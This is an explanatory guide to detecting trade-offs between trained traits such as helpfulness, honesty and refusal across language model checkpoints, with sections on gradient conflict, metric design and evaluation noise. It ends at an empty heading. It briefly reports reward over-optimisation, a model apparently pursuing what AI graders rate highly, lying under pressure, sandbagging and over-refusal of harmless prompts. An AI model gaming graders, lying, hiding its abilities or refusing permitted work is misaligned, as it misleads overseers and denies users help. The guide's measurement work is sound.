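# Detecting when jointly trained model traits begin to trade off during training

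## Why traits that improve together can begin to trade off

Developers train a language model towards several behavioural properties, or traits, at once, such as helping people, being honest, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. No test measures a trait directly, so developers rely on a metric, a score that stands in for the trait but can change when the trait does not.

Early in training, traits often improve together. A model that cannot yet follow a question will be neither helpful nor honest in its answer, so learning to follow questions improves both traits. Later, one trait may keep improving while another gets worse. To see this, a developer needs to test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training, and compare each one's scores. A break is a point in this history of scores after which two traits relate to each other differently.

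### How developers train for several traits

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the next stage, post-training, into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model example questions with good answers to imitate. Preference fine-tuning pushes it towards the kinds of answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sets it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

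The classic form of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer takes a model that already answers questions and collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs to score any answer. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, write the reward model's training goal as raising log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where r is the score and σ squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. This trains the reward model to score the preferred answer clearly higher. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, so training raises the average reward minus β times the drift from that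 point, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

With several traits, the usual approach is to give each one its own reward and add them up:

reward = w₁ × (helpfulness reward) + w₂ × (honesty reward)

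The developer picks the weights, a choice that He and Maghsudi say is often subjective and heavily affects the result. At equal weights, an update that gains three points of helpfulness and loses one of honesty counts as two points of progress in the weighted sum, even though honesty got worse.

The same two traits can improve together or trade off depending on how the developer trains the model. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from a version of Mistral-7B that scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness on one dataset. Putting all the weight on helpfulness raised that score to 9.52 but lowered harmlessness to −11.77. Training on harmlessness alone raised harmlessness to 13.05 but lowered helpfulness to −7.21. Their method, which used both goals, raised helpfulness to 7.48 and harmlessness to 7.92. These scores come from finished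 models, so they don't show when during training the neglected trait began to decline.

### Four patterns in the scores

Between one checkpoint and the next, or over a longer stretch, two traits can do one of four things that matter here.

**Joint improvement** means that both traits improve. Apertus 1.5, a pair of openly documented Swiss models, is an example at the level of averages. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) scored a checkpoint after every post-training stage. The average over 37 benchmarks rose at each stage, going from 47.3% to 55.0% overall for the smaller model and from 52.2% to 61.2% for the larger.

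A trade-off is a stretch of training in which one trait improves while another gets worse. One occurs in the same Apertus checkpoints. The smaller model's score on ToxiGen, a toxic language test, rose from 53.8% to 81.7% over post-training, but refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones also rose sharply during the alignment stages. The average score still went up, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the trade-off.

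**Decoupling** is the loss of an earlier positive relation, so that a change in one trait no longer tells the developer anything about the other. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) followed checkpoints within a DPO stage and found refusal of harmful requests eroding while general ability hardly moved. Refusal got worse, but ability gained nothing in exchange, so "trade-off" would be the wrong word. (To be strict, decoupling also requires that the two moved together beforehand.)

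**Joint decline** means that both traits get worse. In the last training stage of the smaller Apertus model, the MATH benchmark score fell from 44.6% to 41.4% and a tool-use score fell from 52.9% to 48.2%. These scores measure abilities rather than traits, but the pattern is the same.

A developer who looks only at correlation can easily miss that two traits are declining together. Co-movement is a positive relation between the changes in two traits from checkpoint to checkpoint, so it also holds when both are falling. Two traits can also both rise steadily over a run while their small fluctuations around those trends are unrelated. The developer therefore has to check the direction of the scores as well as the relation between their changes.

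### When one update can improve both traits

Training changes a model through a long series of small updates to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For each trait there is a gradient: the direction in parameter space along which that trait's score rises fastest. Write g_h for the gradient of helpfulness, g_s for the gradient of honesty and d for the direction of the update. For a step of small size α,

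change in helpfulness ≈ α (g_h · d)

change in honesty ≈ α (g_s · d)

The dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. It is positive when the vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. A small update therefore improves both traits if it has a positive inner product with both gradients. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, use the same condition for any number of tasks and point out that an update along the average gradient can fail it. This first-order condition ignores how the gradients change during the step, so a large step can satisfy it and still make a trait worse.

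Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, that is, when its cosine is negative. It would be natural to assume that conflict and trade-off are the same thing. They aren't. If training follows the plain sum g_h + g_s, the change in honesty is proportional to

g_s · g_h + |g_s|²

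Even when the first term is negative, the second can outweigh it. If the two gradients have equal length, following their sum can't lower either trait to first order, whatever the angle between them. Honesty falls only when helpfulness's gradient both conflicts with honesty's and is longer. Yu and colleagues also hold that conflict is harmless by itself. They attribute the harm to conflict combined with a large difference in gradient size and high curvature, which makes the gain on the dominant task smaller, and the loss on the other larger, than the gradients predict.

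If following the sum of the gradients would lower honesty, there is nearly always another direction that improves every trait. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe Jean-Antoine Désidéri's result that either some direction improves every objective or the model is at a Pareto stationary point, where the gradients cancel under some set of non-negative weights that add up to one. With two traits and nonzero gradients, they cancel only if they point in exactly opposite directions.

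Pareto dominance compares models without assigning weights to their traits. Model A dominates model B if A is at least as good on every trait and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other available model dominates. A model on the front can't be improved on one trait without getting worse on another. For any model off the front, some available model is better on at least one trait and no worse on the rest, though a given training method may not find it. Every model on the front is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto stationary model may not be on the front, so the lack of a local direction that improves every trait does not prove that no better model exists.

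### A worked example

A toy model with two parameters shows the difference. The example uses exact arithmetic, with no noise and no language model.

Let the parameters be a point on a plane. Helpfulness h is minus the squared distance from (−1, 0), so it is best there, with a score of 0. Honesty s is minus the squared distance from (1, 0). Training starts at (3, 4) and follows the gradient of h + s. At any point (x, y) that gradient is (−4x, −4y), which points straight at the origin. The model therefore moves in a straight line through the points (3t, 4t), with t shrinking from 1 towards 0. Substituting these points into the two scores gives

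h = −(25t² + 6t + 1)

s = −(25t² − 6t + 1)

h + s = −(50t² + 2)

| t | Point | Helpfulness h | Honesty s | Sum | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | −32 | −20 | −52 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 2) | −10.25 | −4.25 | −14.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | (0.6, 0.8) | −3.2 | −0.8 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.12 | (0.36, 0.48) | −2.08 | −0.64 | −2.72 | −0.55 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The sum and helpfulness both rise throughout. Honesty rises until t = 0.12 and then falls from −0.64 to −1. The objectives, the weights and the update rule do not change, so honesty starts to fall only because of the point the model has reached.

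The gradients begin to conflict at t = 0.2, but honesty keeps improving for a while. It starts to decline only when the component of the helpfulness gradient that opposes the honesty gradient is large enough to cancel it. By then, the helpfulness gradient is about 1.8 times as long as the honesty gradient.

The Pareto front is the segment between the two optima, from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). Any point off the segment has a neighbour closer to both ends. When honesty starts to fall, the model is at (0.36, 0.48). Moving straight down to (0.36, 0) would raise helpfulness from −2.08 to −1.85 and honesty from −0.64 to −0.41. So training starts to trade honesty for helpfulness while both could still improve.

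At the point (0.2, 0), honesty is −0.64, equal to its peak on the training path, and helpfulness is −1.44. So most of the later gain in helpfulness, from −2.08 to −1.44, could have happened without lowering honesty from that peak. Only the rest, from −1.44 to −1, required honesty to fall. An observed trade-off may therefore be partly or entirely avoidable.

The spacing of checkpoints also matters. Someone who saved the model only at t = 1, t = 0.5 and t = 0 would see honesty go from −20 to −4.25 to −1 and conclude that both traits had improved throughout. Comparing only the two ends of a training stage would miss the late fall in honesty too. If each checkpoint instead halves the remaining distance to the origin, as happens with small steps at a constant learning rate, honesty rises over the first three intervals and falls in every later one. The first gain is 15.75 points and the first loss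 is about 0.08, which would be very easy to mistake for noise in a real run.

The path ends on the front for a general reason. *ParetoSlider* (2026) restates the classical argument that an exact global optimum of a weighted sum, with all weights positive, is Pareto optimal. If another model were at least as good on every trait and better on one, its weighted sum would be higher, so the first model would not be the optimum. The argument doesn't cover the route to the optimum, or a run that stops early or settles in a merely local optimum, as language model training may well do. It also doesn't follow that every point on the front is the optimum for some choice of weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, stress that fixed weights miss any part of the front that bends inwards, so a good balance may exist even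 if a developer tries a dozen weightings without finding one.

The toy example uses perfectly round hills, but its main factors also matter without that assumption. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proves a related result for models trained with logistic loss. For these models, how much one objective worsens for each unit gained on another depends on the angle between the gradients and the relative distances to the two optima, within bounds that depend on curvature.

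Something similar happens in language models. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward. Adding the two gradients gave average scores of 5.19 for helpfulness and 6.70 for harmlessness. Another rule for combining the gradients, which also adjusts their relative sizes when they agree, gave 5.59 and 6.90. Simple addition therefore did worse on both traits, and the balance it reached between them was avoidable. The comparison covers only finished models, with three runs of each, and the scores come from the same reward models that guided the training. The results seem to be fair evidence that the optimiser missed available gains in both rewards, but weaker evidence of how people would judge the answers.

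### Three causes of a break

Traits can begin to trade off when there is little room left to improve both, as in the toy example. Early in training, almost any sensible update helps both traits. As the model gets closer to the Pareto front, fewer directions help both, and on the front none do.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses the limiting case of RLHF in which the penalty for drift is very weak, so the model concentrates on the answers that score highest under the developer's chosen weights. That model falls short under any other weighting that doesn't have the same best answers. Harder optimisation therefore tends to expose disagreements between weightings that were hidden before.

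Whether two traits can improve together depends on the model as well as on the traits. Lu and colleagues improved accuracy and brevity together in some models, but with the same objectives in Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were consistently less accurate. They suspect that pretraining had already used up the available gains, or that the models lacked the capacity to learn both. The evidence compares different models rather than stages of training in one model, but it suggests that a relation between two traits in one model may not hold in another. They also found that objectives saturate at different speeds, with brevity improving quickly and accuracy taking much longer. Once a score is close to its maximum, it has little room to change, so the traits can look decoupled even if they are still related.

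**A proxy can stop tracking its trait.** Training directly raises a proxy score, which stands in for what the developer wants. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". For example, a reward model might give long answers higher scores. At first, the longer answers are more helpful. Later, the model being trained pads its answers, so the proxy keeps rising while helpfulness stays the same. Each extra sentence is also another chance to state something false, so honesty falls. A chart of the proxy and honesty then appears to show a trade-off between helpfulness and honesty, even though helpfulness is no longer improving. Training past the point where the intended quality stops improving is called over-optimisation. Developers can look for it by comparing the proxy with a held-out score, which comes from an evaluation that plays no part in training.

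The reward model can also be a poor proxy from the start. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. The models trained on both often did worse than those trained on one. They also found neurons that promoted one behaviour and often suppressed the other. If that holds generally, some of the tension between the two traits in a language model's scores comes from the reward model, and a better reward model could remove it.

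**A change of data or training stage.** Unlike the toy model, real post-training does not keep the same objective throughout. A new stage can bring new prompts, a new source of feedback and a new method, which change the gradients. Two traits can therefore begin to trade off abruptly, even when there is still plenty of room to improve both.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve released checkpoints from OLMo 3, an open family of models. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate to 3.0% in the version for ordinary chat. DPO then raised it again, and it was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the same version went from 35.4% to 4.8% and finished at 9.8%. Comparing only the base and final models would have hidden this reversal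 between training stages. The checkpoints differ in both data and objectives, so they cannot show which caused the reversal. The unsafe-answer rates also do not show whether another trait improved as safety worsened, which is needed to establish a trade-off.

A change may also appear in a later stage than the one where it began. *Similar Models Learn Differently* reports an experiment in which models that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining received identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The branch with safety data in that stretch was slightly less capable after post-training, and checkpoints within the DPO stage showed that DPO had added almost nothing to the gap. Someone who looked only at the final models could easily have attributed the gap to the wrong stage. If a new stage also brings a new reward model, the data and the proxy change at the same checkpoint, and the two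 trait scores alone are not enough to separate their effects.

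## Choosing a measurement for each trait

When one score rises and another falls, the traits they measure may not be trading off. A different metric for the same trait can show the opposite change across the same checkpoints. Nearly all the evidence about which metrics do this compares finished models from different developers, so it shows what can go wrong in a training run but not how often.

### Refusal has two error rates

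A model that refuses everything never answers a harmful request, so refusal accuracy has to count refusals of harmless requests as well. Suppose a developer tests two checkpoints on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The earlier checkpoint refuses 90 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. The later checkpoint refuses 98 and 30. Refusal of harmful requests has gone up by 8 points. But balanced accuracy, the average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, has gone down:

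earlier checkpoint: (90% + 90%) / 2 = 90%

later checkpoint: (98% + 70%) / 2 = 84%

Balanced accuracy does not show which error grew. A checkpoint that refuses 70 harmful and 2 harmless requests also scores 84%, but it needs the opposite correction. The developer should therefore record both refusal rates as well as the average.

The two rates also help to tell a more cautious model from a more confused one. Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no decisions, assumes that each request has some level of apparent harmfulness and that the model refuses above a threshold. If apparent harmfulness follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of request, the distance between the two distributions is

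d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful requests) − z(refusal rate on harmless requests)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. For the earlier checkpoint, d′ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. For the later one it is 2.05 + 0.52, or about 2.58. Under these assumptions, the later checkpoint separates harmful from harmless requests just as well as before, and only its threshold has moved.

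Suppose a model starts refusing more harmful requests and more harmless ones during training. If the developer counts unnecessary refusals against helpfulness, this shift looks like a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. If the developer counts them against refusal accuracy, it looks like a decline in one trait. Either choice is defensible, but the developer has to keep it for the whole run. Released models show a similar pattern. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (sets of test items with a scoring rule) and found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too.

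Some safety benchmarks use the F1 score instead. It combines precision, the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe items that the model labels "unsafe":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a share p of a test's items is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, because it catches every unsafe item, and a precision of p, because that share of its labels is correct. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p), although it can't tell the two kinds of item apart. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any p. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) calculates this F1 for R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. There p is 0.527, so the constant answer gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, though all five could tell safe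 from unsafe records to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records, the best rate in the group, but its F1 was only 0.702.

F1 also depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless requests in the test set. With 100 requests of each kind, F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.86 between the two checkpoints above, and balanced accuracy falls too. With 300 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones and the same refusal rates, F1 rises from 0.93 to 0.94, while balanced accuracy still falls from 90% to 84%.

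A safety score that counts completed harm rather than refusals can also mislead. AgentHarm gives a model harmful tasks with several steps, and Wang and colleagues calculated its safety score as one minus the average share of the grading criteria that the model met. The benchmark records refusals separately from this score, so a model that tries to do harm and fails gets credit for safety. The highest score among 18 models, 0.89, went to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that had labelled only 4% of R-Judge's safe records correctly. Its AgentHarm score could come from refusals, failed attempts or both. During training, a model that gets better at long tasks could lose points on this metric without becoming more willing to do harm. The developer would then see a trade-off between ability and safety that the refusal rate does not support.

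### Accuracy, abstention and belief

Honesty metrics mix up at least three properties: how often the model is right, whether it abstains when it does not know, and whether it says what it believes. The first is mostly a matter of knowledge. Here are two checkpoints on the same 100 factual questions:

| Metric | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | 50, 20, 30 | 60, 28, 12 |
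| Accuracy | 50% | 60% |
| Guessing when not correct: wrong / (wrong + abstained) | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong answers among all answers given | 29% | 32% |
| Right minus wrong | 30 | 32 |

At the later checkpoint, accuracy is 10 points higher and the guessing rate is 30 points higher. The score for right answers minus wrong answers barely changes, because the extra correct answers slightly outnumber the extra errors. That score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. If a wrong answer does more harm than 1.25 right answers do good, as may well be true for medical or legal questions, the later checkpoint is worse.

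The guessing rate can mislead too. Suppose the earlier checkpoint had instead learned the answers to 20 of the questions it used to abstain on, and nothing else had changed. It would have 70 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 10 abstentions. Its guessing rate would rise from 40% to 67% without a single new wrong answer, because the denominator excludes correct answers. The developer should therefore plot all three counts, not just a ratio of them.

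Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs the best-known current test of this kind. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers. Leading models differ enormously on it:

- In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy.
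- The lowest rates that Artificial Analysis lists are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In late October, Carbon at high effort had the top score on AA-Omniscience, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that abstained on every question would score 0%. A model with a high rate can still have a good net score. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, now leads on right minus wrong with 67 and on accuracy with 79%, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. Its accuracy is 77% at high effort, so a developer should keep the effort setting the same for every checkpoint.

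Accuracy alone can miss a large change in hallucination rate. Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 56% and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis. But the hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Composite scores can also hide such changes. Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate 5%, as Sebastian Raschka explains. With those weights, the two checkpoints in the table would differ by half a point, because a gain of one point for accuracy would offset most of the 1.5-point loss for guessing.

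None of these metrics can detect a lie. A model lies when it knows the answer and gives another one, but a model that confidently repeats a common mistake may be saying what it believes. The MASK benchmark, by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes lies from mistakes. Testers first ask the model a question in several neutral ways and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They also put the model in a situation that pressures it to say something else, and count a lie if its statement there contradicts the belief. For example, a model might correctly state a drug's side effect when asked directly but deny it when playing the manufacturer's spokesperson. The testers score the accuracy of the belief separately.

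Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, report that MASK found no correlation between honesty and general capability across models. If that also holds within a training run, accuracy could rise for a long time while the rate of lying stayed the same or rose. If the MASK score counts only lies, a checkpoint that learns to dodge the question under pressure will look more honest, so evasions should be counted separately.

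### Helpfulness and the judge

Most questions people ask a language model have no answer key, so developers usually have another language model judge how helpful the replies are. Petrova and Burden describe the best-known check of this practice. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. They also found that model judges were biased towards answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers from their own model family.

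Length is the most awkward of these when comparing checkpoints, because it often changes during training. Suppose a judge compares the helpfulness of a new checkpoint's answers with an old one's on 100 prompts and prefers the new answer 60 times. The new answer is longer on 80 prompts and wins 56 of those, or 70%. On the other 20 prompts it is shorter and wins only 4, or 20%. If it had been longer on exactly half the prompts, with the same win rates, it would have won 45% of the comparisons, which is a small loss rather than a gain.

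This length correction is rough because longer answers may come on prompts that call for them, and shorter answers can be worse. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about code because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A developer can have people read pairs of answers of similar length to see whether the judge's preference still holds.

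A model may also learn what judges like in general. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression of a finished model, but the same pattern is to be expected if training rewards resemble the judge used for evaluation.

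A judge whose scores match those of human raters could still diverge from them once the model's answers change, if it reaches those scores for different reasons. Petrova and Burden's judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated at 0.84 with human raters on scores over 50 test conversations. But the judge and the raters hardly agreed on which listed failures had occurred, with an F1 of 0.11.

Some helpfulness metrics also measure another trait. AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks, gives credit for objectives that the model completes without violating a guardrail. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion. These rules are sensible for choosing a product, but they can hide a trade-off. For example, under a simplified version of this scoring, a checkpoint that completes 70 of 100 tasks but breaks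 a rule in 20 of those scores 50. If the next checkpoint completes 64 and breaks a rule in 4 of those, it scores 60. The score rises even though the model completes fewer tasks, so the developer needs to record completions and violations separately to see the trade-off.

Conversely, safety rubrics can reward helpfulness. The top grade on Petrova and Burden's five-point alignment scale requires an answer to be helpful as well as appropriate, so scores will tend to rise with helpfulness even if nothing else about the model's conduct improves.

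### Why metrics move together when traits do not

Two metrics can share a judge, a set of answers or a dependence on general ability. If the same judge rates the same answers for helpfulness and honesty, a more polished writing style or a lucky sample of answers may raise both scores.

The effect on the correlation can be large. Write the change in the helpfulness score between two checkpoints as H + m and the change in the honesty score as S + m. H and S are the changes in the traits, and m is the shift that the two scores share. If m is unrelated to H and S, then

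covariance of the scores = covariance of H and S + variance of m

Let H, S and m each have a variance of 1, and let the traits' changes correlate at −0.4. The scores then correlate at (−0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.3, so traits that tend to trade off appear to rise and fall together. If m instead raises one score and lowers the other, the scores of unrelated traits correlate at −0.5, and the traits appear to trade off.

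Desai and colleagues found strong signs of such shared-method effects across models. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, and for refusal, safety detection and bias the correlations were frequently near or below zero. They then used a regression to predict the agreement between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. When they divided formats into AI-judged and all others, the coefficient was 0.526 for a shared format and slightly negative for a shared concept. When they used three formats instead, the coefficient for a shared concept rose to 0.138, but a shared format was still the stronger predictor at 0.275.

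Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as refusal may have several real parts, so weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad. But because of that weak agreement, a developer can't swap one refusal benchmark for another halfway through a run and treat the scores as one series.

Petrova and Burden's average correlation of 0.54 between behaviours is probably too high as an estimate of how closely the traits themselves go together. They tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of oversight. A single factor accounted for 60% of the variance, and they read these results as evidence that alignment is largely one property. But one judge scored all the behaviours with one scale, and Desai and colleagues would expect high agreement in that situation. Petrova and Burden also mention that developers may simply train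 for many of these behaviours at once, and their design can't separate these explanations.

General ability is the other common influence. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a measure of their general capability. They called this "safetywashing" because a developer could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. Petrova and Burden's general factor still correlates at 0.72 with an index of capability, which accounts for about half of the factor's variance. Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. A typical BBQ item mentions that Maria and John go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong because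 of prejudice or poor reading.

Early in a run, helpfulness and honesty scores may both rise because the model is becoming more capable. When capability levels off, the scores can stop moving together. This can look like a break in the relationship between the two traits, even if nothing has changed in how they affect each other. Scoring capability separately at every checkpoint lets the developer notice this.

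### Setting up the measurements

Each trait needs at least two metrics from different methods, so that one judge or format can't move both. For refusal, a developer could combine AI-judged replies with tool-use tasks in which software checks what the model did. For honesty, they could combine factual questions that have an answer key with a test of contradictions under pressure, and for helpfulness, preference comparisons with tasks that a program can check. A multiple-choice test is a doubtful second metric for refusal, because the one in the study by Desai and colleagues grouped with other multiple-choice tests and not with the free-answer refusal tests.

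The prompts, the sampling settings and the judge's exact version should stay fixed for the whole run. When Artificial Analysis replaced the judge models for three of its tests in August 2026, most models' overall scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points. A shift of that size is small for a leaderboard but could easily be larger than the change between neighbouring checkpoints. If a judge or a test has to change, the developer can rescore the saved checkpoints with the new version instead of combining scores from both versions in one series.

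Invalid outputs also need a fixed scoring rule. One test in the audit by Wang and colleagues scored resistance to malicious instructions only among valid outputs, and the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. If a checkpoint produces 60 valid outputs in 100 and resists in 54 of them, it scores 90%. Counting the other 40 as failures gives 54%, and counting them as successes gives 94%. A checkpoint that only learns the required format can therefore appear to become safer or less safe. Scoring invalid outputs first as failures and then as successes, as Wang and colleagues did, shows whether the conclusion depends on the rule.

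Finally, the scores need to vary. Desai and colleagues dropped a benchmark if the best and median models differed by less than 5% of the scale, and a developer could apply a similar check to the later checkpoints of an earlier run. In Petrova and Burden's data, sandbagging, which means hiding one's abilities, averaged 4.83 out of 5 and had the weakest positive link to the general factor, possibly only because its scores varied so little. Easy items are still worth keeping because a test at its ceiling can show a decline, but measuring how two traits change together requires harder items that even the late checkpoints sometimes fail.

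## Estimating the noise in checkpoint scores

A developer who scores the same checkpoint twice, with new questions or newly generated answers, will get two different results. The change from one checkpoint to the next can easily be smaller than that difference. Noise can therefore hide a trade-off or make two traits look unrelated when they still move together.

### Questions and answers

A test contains a few hundred questions out of the many it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the whole pool. If a model gets a share p of n questions right,

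standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 questions and 80% correct, that is 1.8 points. For the difference between two checkpoints that answer separate sets of questions, the errors are independent and the standard error is √2 times as large, or 2.5 points. Usually both checkpoints answer the same questions and find mostly the same ones hard, so part of the error cancels:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

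Here r is the correlation between the two checkpoints' results on individual questions. At r = 0.7, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. In this example, both checkpoints get the same 376 questions right and the same 76 wrong. All the uncertainty about the change comes from the other 48 questions, 24 of which only the first checkpoint gets right and 24 only the second.

This paired comparison requires no extra evaluation runs, but the developer has to keep the result for every question, not just the average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends it from two models to many, which suits a series of checkpoints.

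The formulas assume that the questions are independent. In Miller's data, the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, tripled when the calculation accounted for questions that share a passage. Rewordings of one request cause the same problem. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested models for self-interest with 180 prompts, made up of 30 questions in six wordings each. Kaplan therefore used a sample size of 30 to calculate the error bars.

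Another source of noise is the model's own randomness. It picks each word partly by chance, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of finished models on the same questions and found that this noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. The developer can reduce it by generating K answers to each question and averaging their marks. In Miller's analysis,

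variance of the difference = (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K)/n

where ω² measures how much the real difference between the checkpoints varies from question to question, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much each checkpoint's marks vary when it answers the same question again. More answers shrink the σ terms but leave ω² alone.

Scores on a small test remain somewhat noisy even after many repeats. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) scored fixed checkpoints three times, averaging 32 answers per problem each time. It reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30 mathematics problems and 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83.

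Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely word. Suppose the model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The total variance of a single mark is 1/4, and averaging over repeats can remove up to two thirds of it. At temperature zero the variance is still 1/4, but repeats can't remove any of it.

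Wang points out that when checkpoints are scored on a fixed set of questions, the curve reflects variation in the answers and the model but doesn't show the error from the choice of questions. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. A claim that a model has become less honest is about similar questions in general, so it needs wider error bars that include the error from the choice of questions.

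### The judge and the software

Estimates of judge noise seem to conflict. Kaplan compared separately fine-tuned copies of two small models and found that the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed the average safety score of 141 responses from four finished models and attributed 43.8% of its variance to the choice of judge.

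Kaplan had one judge label the same replies twice, and 98.5% of the labels agreed, whereas Messing compared three judges with each other. If a judge always scores five points too high, the absolute score is wrong, and adding questions won't fix it. But the error cancels in the change between two checkpoints if the same judge scores both. Kaplan's figure is therefore the better guide for a run with a fixed judge. The error no longer cancels if training changes the answers in a way that the judge handles badly, which a second judge can help reveal.

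The servers and software used to run an evaluation also add error. In Kaplan's study, scores for the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends that when a score can't be reproduced, developers check for a changed library or script before blaming the random seed. Rescoring one reference checkpoint in every session lets a developer notice such shifts.

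### Fluctuation between nearby checkpoints

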